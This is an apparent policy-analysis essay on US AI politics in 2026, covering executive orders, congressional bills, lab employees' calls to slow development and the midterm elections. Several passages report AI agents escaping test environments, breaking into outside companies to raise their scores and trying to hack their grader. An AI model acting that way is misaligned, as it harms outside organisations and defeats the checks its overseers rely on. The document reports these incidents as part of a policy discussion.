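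Outsiders could check only part of Anthropic's account, because the company had published technical details only for some flaws that developers had already repaired. By late May, maintainers of open-source software had fixed just 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, according to a figure quoted in thezvi's *AI #170*.

GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* mentions voters' worries about jobs and data centers as another reason, besides Mythos, for Trump to change course. Both pushed him in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much either one influenced him.

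### The order Trump postponed and the order he signed

Trump called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity hours before the ceremony planned for May 21, which technology executives were due to attend. Under the order, companies would have volunteered their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. One source said that Trump "just hates regulation," that Sacks hated the order too, and that it was "just something doomers wanted." Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. One person in the industry raised a narrower objection, asking why the Treasury would take a leading role in fixing flaws in AI models when it had no obvious expertise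 in doing so.

The industry was divided over the order. Semafor reports that OpenAI supported it, and that the order's opponents found allies among Vance's staff and in the National Economic Council, whose director had just compared AI models to drugs. Musk publicly denied pressing Trump to drop the order, according to PYMNTS. Most of this account comes from anonymous sources, but they agree that people inside the White House wrote the order and that the decisive objections came from technology investors and executives. During those few weeks, many officials in Washington were more worried about AI than some of the richest men in Silicon Valley were.

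Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order, and Trump signed it on June 2. He held no ceremony this time, PBS reports. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement that works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."
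2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted organizations that receive it next, so that they can strengthen their defenses.

Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would share the flaws that AI finds and decide which to fix first. He ruled out using the arrangement to create compulsory licenses. Tech Policy Press notes that the May draft had ruled them out too, despite talk of an "FDA for AI."

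Biden's 2023 order had required companies to report on their largest models. Trump's was weaker because compliance was voluntary. It was better targeted in one respect, because the NSA would assess models by what they could do instead of how much computing went into them. Governor Newsom had objected to relying on computing as the measure when he vetoed Wiener's bill. But the NSA would test only for hacking ability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that resisted its developers' control, would not qualify unless it was also highly capable at hacking.

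Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser in Trump's science office, called the order a mistake and a significant loss for "the Sacks/accelerationist wing." He thought officials were laying the foundations for licensing and objected to their keeping the details secret. Dave Kasten, another policy specialist, considered 30 days a reasonable compromise but objected that the order did nothing about models that companies use only internally. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos for about a month before the government knew about it. This gap matters most to people who fear that AI will start building its own successors, because that would happen inside a laboratory before any release.

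### The Obernolte-Trahan bill

In the same week, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer called it the most serious AI safety bill yet. In 2024, Obernolte had reported growing doubt in Congress about the gravest warnings.

Under the draft, the largest developers would have to disclose their safety practices, much as California and New York already required. They would also have to hire outside auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's testing office, which would get $100 million a year. Illinois legislators had passed a bill in May that also required audits, but those auditors would check only whether a company followed its own safety plan. Obernolte and Trahan wanted auditors to judge whether the plan was adequate for catastrophic risks and, if not, what the company should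 do instead. The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, but an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, although they could still regulate how people use them. Many groups that had wanted a law like this, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed it for that reason. They feared that the ban would block some child safety laws without replacing them, and that states would be unable to tighten their safety rules if Congress later did nothing. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, thought the trade was worthwhile because the government urgently needed to start building its capacity to supervise AI, and waiting for a later Congress to pass a better bill would delay that work. His argument is stronger the sooner one expects dangerous AI, so the dispute was partly about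 when it would arrive.

Transformer doubted that safety groups would decide the matter. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical.

OpenAI published its own plan that week. The company wanted the testing office to evaluate the most capable models whether or not their developers agreed, but did not want it to have the power to block a release. This was much less than Altman had asked the Senate for in 2023.

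### AI models enter outside systems

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test of their hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused training its models because of it.

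Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models entered three organizations' real systems during tests. Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to review their tests in the same way. On August 4, the British government's AI Security Institute described a further case from its own testing.

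One can read these incidents as ordinary carelessness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and that a mistake in another firm's test environment had connected the models to the internet. In the British case, testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Companies can fix faulty test environments, and nobody reported a disaster.

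According to Axios, once OpenAI's agents were online, they broke into the companies on their own to get a higher score. Carelessness does not explain that behavior. At the end of August, Anthropic was still analyzing the incidents involving its models. Safety researchers had long predicted incidents of this kind, in which an AI harms people without malice because doing so helps it reach its goal. The incidents are therefore modest evidence that advanced AI might escape control, a view that divided the researchers in Field's survey, and much weaker evidence about extinction.

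### Asking Washington for a brake

On June 4, Anthropic had already called for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. It also disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code, but conceded that AI could not yet improve itself without people and might never do so.

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Clark, *Import AI 467*). Amodei signed it, as did chief scientists and co-founders of rival companies. The signatories argued that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American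 government to support an international effort to create the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

Game theorists call this problem the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories would both be safer if both slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up worse off than if they had agreed to slow down. An outside power that can check and enforce an agreement changes these incentives, which is why people in San Francisco were appealing to Washington. An American rule would still not cover China, which explains the request for an international effort.

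The employees wanted the means to slow down to be ready, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a point the blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They did not say what the tools would be or when governments should use them. Some signers went further individually, and Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The statement shows that serious worry had spread well beyond safety specialists, but it cannot show what share of employees were worried, because there was no opposing statement for those who disagreed to sign.

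Altman told reporters at the Capitol the next day that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed with the White House the need to pace AI. Slowing down faced large obstacles. Axios estimated that about 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI. A Chinese company had also just released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download and that was close to the best American ones, so American companies that slowed down could not assume that others would.

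The companies' leaders had their own competing plans, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* sets side by side:

- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed on July 14 that the industry pay for a standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. The tests would be voluntary at first and might become binding.
- Jensen Huang of NVIDIA argued on July 24 for models that anyone can download, because they give more people the tools to defend themselves. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed his letter.
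- Dario Amodei called on July 27 for compulsory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help Chinese companies catch up. He did not ask for a ban on downloadable models.
- Mark Zuckerberg wrote on July 28 that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" would prevent a few companies and governments from controlling the future.

Huang and Zuckerberg feared that too few people would control AI, and Amodei feared that dangerous abilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. Each man's remedy suited his business. Huang sells chips to everyone who builds models, Zuckerberg's company had given its models away for years, and Amodei sells access to models he keeps on his own servers. Altman backed both Huang's letter and the employees' statement, although he also sells closed models.

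At the Hill and Valley Forum in March, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, talked about the need to explain AI's opportunities to people, "especially members of Congress." In *STATEMENT* on August 4, Gottheimer (2026) called the technology's rapid advance "deeply concerning," cited the break-ins and endorsed the employees' letter, which had asked for a way to slow AI down. He wanted mandatory rules for AI in national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity.

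## September to December 2026: Lab employees' warnings and Washington's response

In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow AI down, in wording cautious enough that several of their bosses signed too. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, was blunter when he resigned on September 8. He wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also denied this was a marketing stunt. He wrote that executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

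Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, during three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that his argument was more specific than most summaries of it. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure the researchers were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making that decision alone.

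Two people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Samuel Marks, who leads its research on how people can supervise very capable AI systems, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

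Hubinger's estimate was far higher than that of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The panel's median member gave a 5% chance of AI killing even a tenth of humanity by 2050, assuming rapid progress. Nobody can check either number, and The Next Web notes that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not a company forecast. Marks gave no count to support his remark about seniority. The three posts are good evidence that people doing this work at Anthropic were afraid, but much weaker evidence about how likely the disaster is.

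Critics said, as they had in 2023, that the AI companies were advertising their products by calling them dangerous. That explanation does not fit Coxon well, because he left two months before he would have received any of his shares and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Hubinger and Marks still worked at a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, but admitting that the company has no plan for controlling its future products is an unlikely way to attract investors.

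Within about a day and a half, Coxon's post had 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and much better-known people had been making similar predictions for years. The timing probably helped him. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, so lawmakers had a recent example of AI escaping its makers' control. Many voters were already angry about data centers, and the midterm elections were eight weeks away.

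### Amodei asks for a slower pace

In July, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for mandatory safety tests. On September 12 he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this progress could exceed people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults might be able to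 take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei thought a pause had made little sense when the Future of Life Institute proposed one in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria." Current models could act coherently and deceive people, so he believed that researchers could greatly reduce the danger with even an extra year or two. If alignment research needs ten years, or needs models that do not exist yet, a short delay will reduce the danger much less than he hopes.

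He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they are keeping it.

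Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI did the same. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators would not slow anything down by themselves, but without them no company could be sure that its rivals were keeping a promise to slow down. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

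Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). In May, Musk had reportedly been among those who spoke to Trump before Trump postponed his order on AI and cybersecurity. Altman said progress would still be rapid but should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and other safeguards were well worth it. Three days before the essay, Chris Lehane of OpenAI had written that the company would push for mandatory national safety requirements. He also wanted international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

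Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. A pact among the leading labs would conflict with his July plan to give everyone powerful AI. ABC News also said some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, criticized the proposal from the other side. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but did not want the industry to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay in front. Amodei's request for outside evaluators and government rules partly answers Karpf, but in September the evaluators had only been promised and the rules did not exist.

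### What members of Congress wanted to do

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that by Friday of that week dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Their proposals differed widely. The table draws on that report, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) and *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

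| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Reps. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) | Make developers build in a way for people to shut their AI systems down |
| Pause and ban | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-Texas) | Pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Certification | Rep. Ro Khanna (D-Calif.) | Create an agency, certify new models, and make companies liable for harm, with criminal penalties |
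| Duty of care | Sens. Ted Cruz (R-Texas), Amy Klobuchar (D-Minn.) and John Thune (R-S.D.) | Make developers take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes |
| Select committee | Sen. Ruben Gallego (D-Ariz.) and, in private, Lieu | Set up a bipartisan panel of Congress devoted to AI |

In 2024 Lieu had wanted people who asked for a law to name the specific harm it would prevent, and his own bill did so. He told CNN that people have to be able to turn off AI systems that go rogue, and that if they could not, "we might as well just pack up our bags" and wait for the apocalypse on an island in the South Pacific. Wiener's vetoed California bill had contained a similar shutoff requirement. A law requiring companies to install a switch cannot ensure that the switch will work against an AI that has copied itself elsewhere.

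Moran, Lieu's Republican partner, supported the switch but was much less alarmed. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for deliberate and prudent policymaking.

Sanders wanted to go further than the heads of the laboratories. Amodei's slower pace would still let companies eventually build a superintelligence, whereas Sanders and Casar would forbid it. Anyone who takes Coxon's warning literally might reasonably prefer their plan. It is also the most exposed to the objection that China would keep going, because an American ban would not bind Chinese companies.

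Cruz's change of tone surprised people more. In 2025 he had led the Senate attempt to stop states from regulating AI. After Coxon's post he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were necessary. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, went much further and said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first."

Coxon probably did not change Cruz's mind, since Cruz seems to have been negotiating a safety bill since at least the end of July. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report from about that time that he, Klobuchar and Thune were close to proposing one. Cruz also described the danger more narrowly than Coxon. He said the bill would deal with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats," which people could cause with AI's help, while Coxon mainly feared an AI that improves itself beyond anyone's control.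 Cruz also still wanted a federal standard to address what he called the patchwork of state laws.

Some lawmakers did not believe the warning. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their credibility. The lawmaker conceded that Congress needed to understand AI better, and liked the idea of a select committee because it would save the lawmaker's staff from learning the subject.

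One anonymous remark cannot show how common that reaction was, but it suggests why the executives Coxon accused of softening their language might have done so. An honest engineer who thinks extinction is likely can either say so, which Washington will find hard to believe, or say something milder that leaves out their greatest fear.

### Johnson and Trump refuse to hurry

House Speaker Mike Johnson had more power over what happened next than any of these members. On Sunday, September 13, he told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China." He wanted lawmakers to avoid panic, treat AI as they had earlier technologies, and meet with the companies' top executives. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) contrasts him with Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican who had called for a special session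 on AI.

Johnson's argument assumes that rules would delay American companies more than they would delay China. Amodei claimed that the companies could slow down together without giving up the American lead, but he left an agreement with China until his last step and admitted that some steps might be much harder than others. In July a Chinese company had released a downloadable model nearly as good as the best American ones, which made the lead look small. Someone could cite a small lead in support of Johnson, because it makes delay riskier, or of Amodei, because it makes an agreement with China more necessary.

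Trump responded on Monday evening in three Truth Social posts, days before he was due to host China's president, Xi Jinping. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quotes the posts at length. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He alleged "a sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China, and mocked Amodei for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel.'" He also called AI a golden goose that nobody should kill.

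He also made a more practical argument, that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers over these companies." This argument had some merit. According to The Next Web, the White House had invoked national security powers in June to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. But such powers are useful only if the president decides to use them, and they do not specify in advance which tests a company has to run.

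The conspiracy theory is harder to defend, because the people asking for restrictions that weekend included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who had more to gain from AI's success than almost anyone. Trump also treated people who feared superintelligence and people who did not want a data center near their homes as one group, though many of the data centers' opponents had never worried about extinction. Marc Andreessen had similarly combined the existential risk and tech ethics camps in 2023.

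Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic minority leader, accused the administration of "looking the other way." He demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips, and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

The usual descriptions of the two coasts fit poorly, at least for that week. Washington's most powerful politicians were less worried than several of Silicon Valley's most powerful executives, but Sanders wanted stricter limits than any of those executives did.

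### Why Congress passed nothing before the election

When members returned on September 14, the House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the campaign. Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centers and gave no sign of wanting a broader AI bill.

Many Democrats were already talking about AI as a task for 2027, when they hoped to control one or both chambers. Joe Morelle of New York said it should be a top priority of the next Congress and that Republicans should be ashamed for doing nothing. The complaint was fair, since Republicans were in charge, but waiting also suited the Democrats, who had less reason to compromise in September if they expected to write the bill themselves in January.

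AI also falls under too many committees, because it affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, and the committees responsible for those subjects rarely act together. Gallego's proposed select committee was meant to help with this. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea was widely supported, but some members privately resented it because the new committee might take over subjects that belonged to their own. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to make AI a priority but had not decided whether to create the committee.

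Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought none of this excused the delay. He said fixing the federal deficit was complicated but AI was "so straightforward," since everyone, including the industry, wanted regulation. The Senate negotiations suggest that regulating AI is not as straightforward as he said.

According to Gold's sources, the bill that Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating with Thune, the Senate majority leader, was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators did not publish a text, so outsiders learned about it from aides and lobbyists. Reuters reported that the senators were considering a *duty of care*, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and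 would override state AI laws.

A duty of care requires a company to prevent certain harms but lets it decide how. Wiener's California bill had used a similar standard, "reasonable care." Lawmakers then do not have to write specific tests into a statute, where they would soon be out of date. But someone has to decide what is reasonable, and in an industry this new, the only available comparison may be with what other companies already do. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical because they thought the bill might let the industry police itself. OpenAI was the most supportive. Lehane had asked Congress to show "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection."

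In the July talks, according to Newsquawk, Anthropic pushed for companies to disclose the risks of their systems to the public but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. It had taken much the same position on California's bill in 2024. Its leaders had become much more worried about the danger since then, but they still preferred disclosure rules to giving officials the power to stop companies.

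On September 16 a large group of organizations wrote to Thune and Schumer with their own conditions. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for three things:

- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent auditors should examine models, and companies should have to let them.
- States should remain free to pass stricter rules than Congress does.

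The letter's signers included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the Future of Life Institute, which had spent years warning about extinction. They also included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, whose usual concerns are consumers, children and corporate power. All of them signed a statement that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." In 2023 many people who worked on present-day harms had dismissed that sort of language as a distraction. The letter brought together two camps that Arnold and Toner had argued in 2024 could cooperate on audits and reporting.

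Their third condition was incompatible with Cruz's main goal since 2025, which was to override state laws. If the senators did that, they would lose the support of these groups and probably of many Democrats. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) had already described a quarrel over how far the bill should go. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, were meanwhile pressing party leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

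By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was frustrated and that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill. His committee therefore could not amend and vote on it until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

### A voluntary accord and a stricter plan

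The same day, Trump and Johnson met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House. Trump and Amodei, whom Trump had insulted two weeks earlier, both signed a voluntary agreement on safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signers as Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA.

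The companies promised to set up strong internal controls and have an independent auditor assess whether the controls worked. Each company would also form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump planned to name about ten people to oversee the arrangement, which he called "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution," according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

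The Obernolte-Trahan draft in June and the September 16 letter also included outside audits. But under the accord, a company's own directors would evaluate the results, and a company that ignored the results would break no law. The accord also did not require anyone to slow down, which may be why Zuckerberg could sign it alongside Amodei. The signers acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Amodei sounded unconvinced that the accord was enough. He said that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion."

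Still, in two weeks Trump had gone, at least in public, from saying that AI needed no guardrail but himself to praising companies for accepting guardrails. He said the executives understood that they had to police themselves. The meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI and took place five weeks before an election, so it is weak evidence that he had come to share those fears.

Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of Thune's negotiations. On October 7 she published a much stricter plan. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents the plan as six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI.

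Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a framework in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards, would set safety standards for frontier models. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies were complying. One of Cantwell's aides said that officials with national security expertise might check whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside specialists might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from tests.

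Cantwell's list of dangers included loss of control, agents "escaping secure testing environments," and AI that improves itself without human instruction. Her plan would require developers to report unsafe cases of such self-improvement. Two years earlier, Schumer's group had asked congressional committees to define AGI. Cantwell's plan also covered children's use of AI, training for workers, and AI's use in important decisions about people. It therefore combined the fears of the Bay Area's safety researchers with Washington's older ones, as the Blumenthal-Hawley framework had in 2023.

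Cantwell's own record shows how quickly opinion was moving. Earlier in 2026 she had co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, to have the government develop *voluntary* standards for testing AI. Her new plan was not yet a bill, and it did not settle how the government would punish violations. Her aide said the penalties could be civil or criminal. Enforcement was one of the points that had held up the Senate talks. The plan mattered mainly because Cantwell stood to become the committee's chair again if Democrats won the Senate.

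### The November election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. In Hendrix (2026), *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, three people from technology policy groups discuss what the result meant for AI and disagree about what mattered most.

Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the election the most expensive in American history, with by far the most direct corporate spending. He said that AI and big technology companies had put huge sums overwhelmingly behind Republicans. Musk alone might have spent up to half a billion dollars, though nobody yet knew the total. Weissman considered that spending a big failure and said that resentment of technology companies had been intense in races around the country.

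Transformer similarly judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups supporting AI safety had done well. But when one party wins by wide margins, most of the money spent on the other side looks wasted, whatever the donors wanted. The results therefore do not show that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money or that they shared the safety groups' fears.

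Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington digital rights group, said people were calling it the affordability election. She thought voters felt that neither the economy nor the government was working for them, and wanted officials to do something about the changes they kept hearing AI would bring. Brian Chen, policy director at Data & Society, thought opposition to Trump was the most lasting force in the election.

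Transformer's analysis supports Givens and Chen more than Weissman, because it found that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The ballot measures were about data centers, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Those results are a poor test of what voters think about superintelligence, because they were choosing whether to have a large building near their homes. None of Hendrix's three guests mentioned extinction in their opening remarks as an issue that had moved voters.

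Chen doubted that the public's hostility would give Congress a clear direction. He observed that progressives, centrists and conservatives all now said they were against AI, and that each would present their policies as a way to punish technology companies. He did not know whether voters mainly wanted lower utility bills or broader measures against concentrated wealth. A Congress elected on these grievances could satisfy many of them without requiring safety tests of frontier models.

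The new Congress could still take up the proposals made before the election. On the Democratic side, they ranged from Cantwell's standards and continuous testing to Sanders's ban. Among Republicans, Cruz wanted a narrower federal law that would deal with the states, Moran supported Lieu's kill switch, and Johnson preferred a partnership with the companies. Democrats would control the committees from January 2027, but Trump could still veto any bill Congress passed.

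Weissman thought Congress had another opportunity to regulate AI, though he said the direction was very much undecided. He estimated that the previous opportunity, after the release of ChatGPT, had lasted about six months.

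## Why the two places judge AI danger differently

People in the Bay Area were worrying about losing control of AI nearly two decades before most members of Congress gave it any thought. By late 2026, both places had many people who were frightened of AI, and powerful people who were not. The five common explanations for the difference are that people in San Francisco may see stronger models, accept a different kind of evidence, have different things to gain, know different people, or remember the internet more fondly. Several of these could be true at once. Each leads to testable predictions, though good data for testing them is rare.

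### Who has seen the strongest models

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, employees of the AI laboratories work with new models weeks before the public does and get early training data on later models months ahead. The article compares an Anthropic data scientist, who watches models improve all day, with a manager who uses one to look things up and write better emails. Both could be judging sensibly from what they have seen. The people Rinehart met told him similar stories of working on AI or close to it, seeing how fast it was improving, learning about existential risk, and coming to want guardrails.

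Greater use of AI does not seem to explain why Californians fear it more than people in Washington do, because people in Washington seem to use it at least as much. Anthropic divides each state's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 is average. The District of Columbia had the highest score, 3.82, while California came third and New York fourth.

Figures for businesses are similar. Mental Floss reports that 22.5% of businesses in the District said they used AI in early 2026, just behind Colorado and Arizona. *Washington, D.C., Arizona, and Colorado Lead in Reported Business AI Use* (O'Bannon, 2026) ranks the District first for the first half of the year. Comparing the District with whole states favors it because city dwellers use AI about twice as much as rural people. But *The cities using AI the most aren't the ones building it* (Wink, 2026) compares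 metropolitan areas using Census data, and Washington is still among the leaders, with Denver and Phoenix.

Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026) covers AI use by individuals instead of businesses. Maryland and Virginia, which include Washington's suburbs, had adoption rates of 36.3% and 34.7%, compared with 31.3% nationally, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the highest rate of any county, including those in Silicon Valley, was in Williamsburg, Virginia, a college town where 73.7% of working-age people used AI.

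What people do with AI may matter more than how often they use it. In Anthropic's data, people in the District were especially likely to use it to edit documents and search for information, while Californians were especially likely to use it to write code. Programmers can watch a model do a day's work and then run the code to check it, so they learn much more about what the model can do than someone who asks it to tidy a memo.

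The evidence about unreleased models fits the explanation better. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos before the government knew about it, and officials were alarmed too once they had some of the same information. But early access does not alarm everyone. Mark Zuckerberg can use Meta's unreleased models, and he opposed a coordinated slowdown.

Lawmakers' technical training is also an imperfect guide to how they judge AI danger. Ted Lieu, Bill Foster and Don Beyer all had some and worried about AI early. Beyer, who represents Northern Virginia, wrote after Jacob Coxon's resignation that he hoped such warnings would persuade his colleagues to act swiftly. But Jay Obernolte, who also had technical training, was reporting doubts in 2024. Training may have helped some members worry sooner, but it wasn't necessary by September 2026, when the members who sounded most alarmed included Chris Murphy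 and Ted Cruz, who are lawyers, and Bernie Sanders, who studied political science.

### Forecasts and precedents

An engineer who thinks in expected values may treat a 5% chance of catastrophe as enough reason to act. A lawyer or a congressional aide is more likely to ask who has been hurt and how the law has handled similar harm before. The legal scholar John McGinnis took the second approach when he contrasted the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of consensus about existential risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) replies that precaution in international law calls for cost-effective measures, which means finding the cheapest way to reach a safety goal, not proving that the benefits of safety exceed the costs.

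Some scholars want less focus on worst cases. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) reviews the assumptions behind existential risk and recommends studying how societies actually build AI into their institutions.

People in Washington often respond to incidents and ignore forecasts. The extinction statement of 2023 produced no federal law, while a model that could find real software flaws changed the administration's policy within weeks. But they do act on predictions, more readily when the threat is one they already know, such as a foreign rival or a faked video. Officials restricted chip sales to China in 2022 because of what China might do with the chips, and the fear of losing an AI race is also a forecast. Rinehart heard Senator Amy Klobuchar say of deepfakes, "We've got to get ahead of it," a phrase he kept hearing in his discussions about AI.

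### Regulate now, or wait and learn

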